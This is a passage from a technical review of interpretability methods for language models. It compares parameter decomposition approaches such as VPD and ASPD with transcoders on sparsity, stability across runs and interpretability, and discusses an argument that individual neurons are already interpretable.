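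- **By parameters.** This counts the numbers stored in all the active pieces. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix contains 3,840 numbers, while a per-layer latent contains 1,536. A cross-layer latent has a separate write direction for each layer that it affects.

VPD had a smaller increase in loss than both kinds of transcoder on all three counts. However, the test measured the model's final output, which favoured VPD. VPD trains on that output, whereas the transcoders had trained in the usual way, by matching activations at each layer. VPD also trained on more data, about 13 billion tokens compared with 500 million for the transcoders.

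The researchers then retrained the transcoders to match the final output, as VPD does. This requires a choice about what each transcoder receives as input. It can receive the original model's activations (clean input), or activations that include the errors of the transcoders before it (propagated errors). A third option is to replace only one MLP layer at a time. These are the increases in loss for per-layer transcoders:

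| Trained with | Tested the same way | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 with propagated errors |
| Propagated errors | As low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean input |
| One layer replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |

VPD's increase was between 0.32 and 0.42 in all three tests. It therefore lost its overall advantage, and the best transcoders beat it when the test matched their training. With 16 active latents per layer, for instance, transcoders trained on clean input had an increase of about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. (VPD's figures are hard to reconcile with the increase of 0.23 when only the necessary subcomponents remained in all 24 matrices, since masking the MLPs alone should do less damage. The two evaluations may have differed in some other way.)

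Bushnaq and colleagues emphasise how badly the transcoders did when the test didn't match their training. A transcoder trained with propagated errors learns to correct the errors of earlier transcoders. When those errors are absent, its corrections introduce new ones. If it had learned only what the original MLP does, the type of test should matter much less. One would expect VPD to be stable across tests if its subcomponents are parts of the original computation.

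But VPD's training also gave it an advantage in this comparison. It masks random subsets of matrices during training, which covers conditions like those in all three tests, whereas each transcoder was trained in only one of those conditions. Transcoders trained on a random mixture of the three might be equally stable, but the comparison didn't include any. The results show that VPD can compete with transcoders on sparsity and reconstruction, but not that its greater stability comes from decomposing parameters.

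### How easily people can interpret the subcomponents

A sparse decomposition is of little use if nobody can tell what its parts do, so Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with intruder detection. A language model judge receives several text examples that activate a subcomponent and one "intruder" that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. This should be easier if the other examples have something in common. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. For VPD, the researchers used importance scores to decide which examples activate a subcomponent, and chose intruders with a similar density of activations.

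VPD's results depended strongly on how low scores were treated. Its subcomponents did much worse when every score above 0 counted as active than when only scores above 0.1 did. With the higher threshold, they did about as well as latents from transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than latents from transcoders trained on the final output. The researchers justify the threshold with the masking results, in which removing everything with a score below 0.1 hardly changed the loss. This is reasonable, but it means VPD's scores include a fair amount of meaningless low-level activity.

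The test measures whether the inputs that need a subcomponent resemble one another, but not whether the subcomponent performs a single computation on them or whether a person can identify that computation.

The researchers also had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google language model, write a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents. For each subcomponent, they gave the model up to 30 text examples, with the importance score and the strength of the subcomponent's response marked wherever it was active. They also provided lists of the tokens that most often accompanied this activity, and warned in the prompt that positive and negative responses might correspond to two different roles.

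Many subcomponents seem to have clear roles. For example, one in the second layer's value matrix is active on "and", "or", "but" and "&". But the automatic labels for these roles can be wrong, especially when a role depends on position rather than meaning. Two query subcomponents in the same layer tend to be active just after the first token of a text, and their labels don't reflect this.

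## Whether the components are the network's own mechanisms

A decomposition can reproduce a network's outputs using only a few components at a time even if those components are not the network's own mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore claim only that components are strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms if they are faithful, minimal and simple, and if the unneeded ones can be removed in any combination. They add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

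### The premises

To get from these properties to the conclusion that the components are the mechanisms, one needs six premises:

1. The network has separate mechanisms, and no input uses all of them.
2. The mechanisms are vectors in parameter space that add up to the weights.
3. Removing the mechanisms that an input doesn't use, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each mechanism is simple by the chosen measure.
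5. Only one set of components has all these properties.
6. The method finds that set.

Bushnaq and colleagues take the first premise for granted. The second and third together form the assumption of parameter linearity. The fourth depends on rank and frequency of use, which they regard as stand-ins for a better measure. The sixth does not yet hold for their language model, because a long enough search finds masks that ruin the output.

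The fifth premise has the least support. The first four describe what a network's mechanisms would be like, but even if that description is accurate, several different sets of components could fit it.

The approach excludes some wrong decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that components are only a different set of coordinates for the original weights, so any combination of them is a possible setting of the same network, which isn't true of a transcoder's latents. But the unrelated experts described earlier were also valid settings of the same architecture, so this property isn't enough to identify the right decomposition.

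### A component for cats or cars

The fifth premise can fail in the earlier example, where cats and cars never appear together and a matrix writes the same vector for both. Suppose the matrix reads them along perpendicular directions. We could describe it as one component, "cat OR car", or as two, one for cats and one for cars. Both descriptions have all the required properties. In each, the components add up to the matrix and have rank one, and at most one is needed for any input. If there are two, the car component contributes nothing when the input is a cat, so removing any part of it is harmless.

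The choice then depends on details of the method. APD's description length slightly favours one component, while VPD's frequency penalty favours two.

Both descriptions of the weights are correct. If later layers treat cats and cars alike, "cat OR car" is a category the network uses, and the decomposition will show it at the next matrix, which receives the same vector in both cases and so must have the same subcomponents active for both. VPD would describe two routes into a shared category. That description is also more useful to someone who wants to change how the network handles cars without affecting cats.

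The same penalty could further split cats into breeds, but only if the network has a separate direction for each breed. If cats occur at 100 positions, dividing them into ten breeds at 10 positions each would then lower the penalty (before its weight is applied) from 666 to 346. If all the breeds share one cat direction, the split fails because each breed would need every piece that reads that direction.

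### A layer that performs one linear map

The limit is clearest for the purely linear layer that Braun and colleagues used to argue against feature splitting. Suppose its activations have d dimensions and its inputs point in all directions.

Suppose d = 2 and a transcoder can use only one active latent per input. With 10 latents in evenly spaced directions, the largest error is about 31 per cent of the output's length. With 100 latents it is 3 per cent, and with 1,000 it is 0.3 per cent. Adding latents always reduces the largest error, so there is no natural point at which to stop adding them.

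A parameter decomposition should stop at d pieces, as SPD did with the identity matrix in its toy model. When inputs come from all directions, almost none are exactly perpendicular to a piece's read direction, so nearly every input needs every piece. Fewer than d pieces cannot add up to the map.

Treating the map as a single mechanism also seems right as an explanation. If 500 features pass through a 100-dimensional map, one 100-by-100 matrix determines what happens to all of them, including features nobody has identified. A list of 500 separate rules would only repeat what the matrix specifies.

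### The objection that SPD can only return the whole matrix

One objection to SPD is that it has nothing to offer for computation in superposition, where people most need help. Each matrix performs a linear map, so SPD seems to have only two possible results. It can give each feature its own piece if there are no more features than the larger of the matrix's two dimensions, and otherwise it must return the whole map. The network with 100 functions fits this pattern, since SPD split its input matrix by function but left its output matrix whole.

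The reply is that SPD doesn't test a matrix in isolation. It compares final outputs, so a nonlinearity after the matrix can make pieces removable that would otherwise be needed. A small example confirms this. Take the matrix

```
[  1   1 ]
[ -1  -1 ]
[  1  -1 ]
```

followed by a ReLU on each of its three outputs, and let the only inputs be these four:

| Input | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
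| (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 1, 1) |

The matrix is the sum of four rank-one pieces, one for each input. Each piece reads along its input and writes the output beside it. On (1, 0), the pieces for (0, 1) and (0, −1) contribute nothing. The piece for (−1, 0) makes the second output negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The other three inputs work the same way, so the decomposition passes the strict ablation test exactly, with more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

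The example shows that such a decomposition is possible, contrary to the objection, but SPD might not find it. Splitting the matrix into its two columns also needs only one piece per input, with each column handling two opposite inputs, so SPD's importance loss is the same for the two columns as for the four pieces. VPD's frequency penalty would favour the four pieces.

The objection is stronger as a complaint about the evidence. None of SPD's toy networks has a matrix that needs more pieces than its larger dimension, and VPD's language model isn't clearly a case either. The two MLP matrices in its second layer have 462 living subcomponents between them, although each could have rank 768. Even the first layer, which has the most, averages only 618 per matrix. A good test would be a model that recognises more two-word phrases than its activations have dimensions. SPD ought to find one piece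 of the input matrix for each phrase.

The two sides also disagree about whether SPD should leave output matrices whole. Defenders of SPD say this is usually correct, because a network in superposition would add a lot of noise if it wrote each circuit's result back separately. Critics answer that every MLP in a transformer has a direct linear path to the final output, so SPD should then fail to divide any MLP's output matrix.

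VPD divides the output matrix of the third MLP layer into subcomponents, six of which are active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and hardly at all on the same character elsewhere. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the write direction of one of the six, the model began to predict surprised faces, so that subcomponent evidently has a specific effect. It is less certain that the division as a whole is right. SPD also split an output matrix that its developers think should stay whole when the importance weight was too high, and VPD's frequency penalty also favors splitting.

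### Feature splitting in a language model

To measure feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their language model four times, with half, one, two and four times the original 38,912 subcomponents. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once in a million tokens. Every run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 alive subcomponents, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. (The figure of almost 10,000 given earlier uses a different threshold.) In contrast, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all their latents. The researchers report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD.

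They also tested for splitting directly by checking, for each latent or subcomponent in a smaller decomposition, whether the larger one contained more than one with a similar write direction (cosine similarity above 0.5). This was true of 57.0 per cent of latents when they compared the small per-layer transcoder with the large one, and of 2.7 per cent of subcomponents when they compared VPD's smallest and largest runs.

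The second result is weaker than it looks. When two VPD runs of the same size start from different random values, the best matches between their write directions average only 0.48. Many subcomponents therefore have no counterpart by this standard, so they can't have two. The steady count is better evidence, because the largest run had about 150,000 spare subcomponents and nearly all of them went unused. It shows that VPD settles on a consistent number of subcomponents, but the subcomponents themselves could still differ from run to run.

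### Agreement between training runs

If a network has one true set of mechanisms and a method finds it, repeated runs should return the same set. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD and several transcoders with five random seeds each. For every object in one run they found the most similar object in another, and then averaged the cosine similarities:

| Objects compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
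| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD components, after grouping | 0.32 |
| VPD subcomponents, as rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| Untrained VPD subcomponents, as rank-one matrices | 0.01 |

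The score for whole subcomponents is lower partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. A score of 0.28 corresponds to about 0.53 for each direction, which is far above chance but lower than one would expect if the method repeatedly found the same objects.

Some of the disagreement between runs could come from linear maps, which can be split into directions in many ways. If two runs found the same 50-dimensional map and each split it at random into 50 perpendicular directions, the best matches between their directions would average only about 0.35. Grouping the subcomponents should remove this kind of disagreement, but it raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. This suggests that arbitrary directions are not the main cause, although the researchers had not tuned their grouping method carefully.

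The researchers are unsure how much weight to give these scores and doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Networks learn easily partly because many different settings of their weights work well. There might likewise be many equally good and mechanistically faithful decompositions. Incomplete training could also produce different results from different seeds, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

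High agreement across seeds wouldn't show that the components are the network's own mechanisms either, because repeated runs can share a bias. The per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way agreed best across seeds, and these are also the methods that split features.

### Letting activations choose the decomposition

Cao and colleagues use the network's activations to choose between decompositions, because activations show what information is present when a component acts. Their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD, September 2026), pairs every rank-one component with a feature of the activations.

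Ideally, they would remove each component and measure its effect on each feature, and then prefer decompositions in which every component affects few features. With 36,864 of each, that would take about 1.4 billion tests per training step. ASPD builds the pairing into its structure instead:

1. An encoder reads the activations that pass between layers and selects the features present at each position, 32 on average.
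2. A decoder has to reconstruct those activations from the selected features, as in a sparse autoencoder.
3. Each selected feature switches on its partner component, and all the other components stay off.
4. The active components together have to reproduce the output of the weight matrix.

A component in ASPD describes what the matrix does when a particular feature is present. Cao and colleagues also tested a transcoder as a parameter decomposition. In the transcoder, the same vector determines whether a component is on and serves as its read direction.

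They compared the methods on three pretrained models, using one matrix from each. In Qwen-3-8B it was the output matrix of one attention layer:

| Measure | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection (chance is 0.20) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Overlap between the tokens that activate two components | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Match in meaning with the feature a component affects most (chance is 0) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
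| Precision of edits, relative to random edits | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Share of an edit's effect that falls on the target feature | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.020 |

For the last two rows, they deleted the components with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature from a separately trained sparse autoencoder, and measured how much that feature changed compared with all the others. ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as precise as random ones, but about 95 per cent of the change still fell on other features. Deleting the transcoder's components concentrated almost as much of the change on the chosen feature. Its ratio was lower because random deletions of its components were more precise than random deletions of ASPD's.

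VPD's near-chance scores call for some caution, because Cao and colleagues gave it the same importance weight in all three models, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that this setting usually needs extensive tuning for each new model. Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting the sparsity loss automatically and ignoring low scores, but neither solved the problem on the larger models. There may be a more basic difficulty in applying VPD to one matrix of a deep network. If other layers can largely make up for changes to that matrix, the final output gives little information about how to divide it. Adding ASPD's loss on the matrix's own output helped VPD only slightly on Qwen-3-8B, raising its intruder detection score from 0.22 to 0.24.

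### A known circuit in GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, using 6,144 components for each. They then examined how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads matter for this task, and Cao and colleagues used those findings to guide their analysis.

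The components correspond to the known steps. One head has a component that is active on repeated names and tokens, and another has a component for induction. Both feed a later head whose components respond to names, and more strongly to a name's second occurrence. This head attends from the final "to" back to the second "John", and its output steers the next heads away from John, so they attend to "Mary". Deleting one query component and one key component from the head that handles the repeated name sharply reduced its attention to the second "John".

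The deletions are good evidence that these components affect the attention patterns, but the explanation of the final answer is less complete. In the head that copies the name, the most important component on "Mary" represents women in general, promoting women's names and suppressing men's. The team found no component specific to Mary, and the component for women does not explain how the model chooses between Mary and Anna. They traced the circuit on only this one sentence.

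### What local matching gives up

ASPD has no loss that makes its components sum to the weights, and no ablation loss to test whether unused components can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding both to the transcoder version. On Qwen-3-8B, the penalty on the sum lowered its intruder-detection score from 0.60 to 0.36, and the ablation loss lowered it to 0.22. They still think the ablation loss is useful, because it should make components independently editable and prevent feature splitting, but they don't know whether such components can be obtained in practice.

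Without these losses, the argument that components with these properties are mechanisms no longer applies. ASPD also fails the linear map test, because each weight matrix is a linear map on its own, and ASPD splits it by its input features, however many there are. In GPT-2 small, ASPD has eight components for every activation dimension. Cao and colleagues found many components for "a token that follows a name", but only a few mattered to the circuit, and they mention feature splitting as one possible reason.

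Because ASPD matches each matrix's own output, it has to reproduce interference that later layers ignore, a drawback it shares with APD's loss on hidden activations. The benefit is that its training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of a deep model.

ASPD and VPD seem to serve different purposes. ASPD describes what a matrix does to each feature, while VPD searches for parts of the network that can be removed on most inputs. ASPD's description may be easier to read, as the scores suggest, even if it doesn't list the network's parts.

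### Starting from loss gradients

Gradients of the loss offer another way to choose directions in parameter space. Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that networks learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, called quanta. To look for quanta in a small language model, they computed the gradient of the loss for individual predicted tokens and clustered the tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions. One cluster contained numbers that continue a sequence. The method groups predictions by the skill they seem to need, but it doesn't divide the weights among the skills, and it puts each prediction in a single cluster even if the prediction draws on several skills.

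Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) removed that last restriction in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. They take the gradient of the difference between the network's output on an input and a reference output. They then learn low-rank directions in parameter space, so that a few of them are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any one input. The directions don't have to sum to the weights.

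That freedom makes the result easier to obtain but harder to interpret as a list of mechanisms. The earlier two-weight network multiplies each input by its own weight and adds the results. On the input (1, 0), the gradient of its output with respect to the weights is (1, 0) whether the first weight is 1 or 0. The gradient indicates which weight change would affect the output on that input, but not whether the network has already learned anything in that direction. By contrast, a decomposition that sums to the weights would assign nothing to a weight of zero.

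### The case against neurons

All these methods are based on the assumption that a network's neurons are the wrong units. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, the company where several of VPD's authors work, disputed this in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. Its main figures, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, come from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. (A pole is presumably the positive or negative side of a neuron's range.) About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

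Cammarata helped propose superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons, but he now thinks that most of them result from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that first detected one thing comes to detect related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to some Bengali text and to some encoded web addresses, which contained "pr" words when decoded.

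Cammarata gives the example of a neuron in an image model that researchers long cited because it responded to both cats and cars. He now says it detects a V shape. If he is right, the network never had a "cat OR car" category, and the question of whether to split it arose because researchers labeled the neuron poorly. A decomposition that gave cats and cars separate components would then hide the shape they share.

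This reinterpretation can go too far, because an observer who is inventive enough can find a common theme in almost any small set of examples. Cammarata counts a neuron with two or three related meanings as one neuron with grouped meanings. The V-shape description needs to predict the neuron's response to new images, including V shapes that are neither cats nor cars. thezvi considers the work an important update but warns that the figures behind the apparent jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent interpretable neurons aren't directly comparable.

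Braun and colleagues complained that neurons mix unrelated jobs and that descriptions in terms of neurons are needlessly long. The claim would weaken only the first complaint. Even if each neuron had one job, hundreds of neurons could share the same job, or every input could need thousands of them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a paper from the research group Transluce that argues that descriptions based on neurons are less wasteful than people had thought.

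Neurons can be compared directly with learned components because they already form a parameter decomposition. Each MLP neuron corresponds to one row of the layer's input matrix and one column of its output matrix. Each row or column, with zeros everywhere else, is a rank-one matrix, and across all neurons these matrices add up exactly to the layer's weights. Researchers could count how many neurons are needed for an input under random and adversarial masks, and compare that number with VPD's count for the same layer. If neurons are the natural units, VPD's subcomponents should also tend to line up with them.

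Even if every MLP neuron had a single function, attention layers would remain a separate problem, since they have heads instead of such neurons. In VPD's language model, the query and key subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens have substantial weight in several heads, so this behaviour does not belong to any one head. Removing the interaction between these subcomponents destroys attention to recent tokens in every head where it was strong or moderate.
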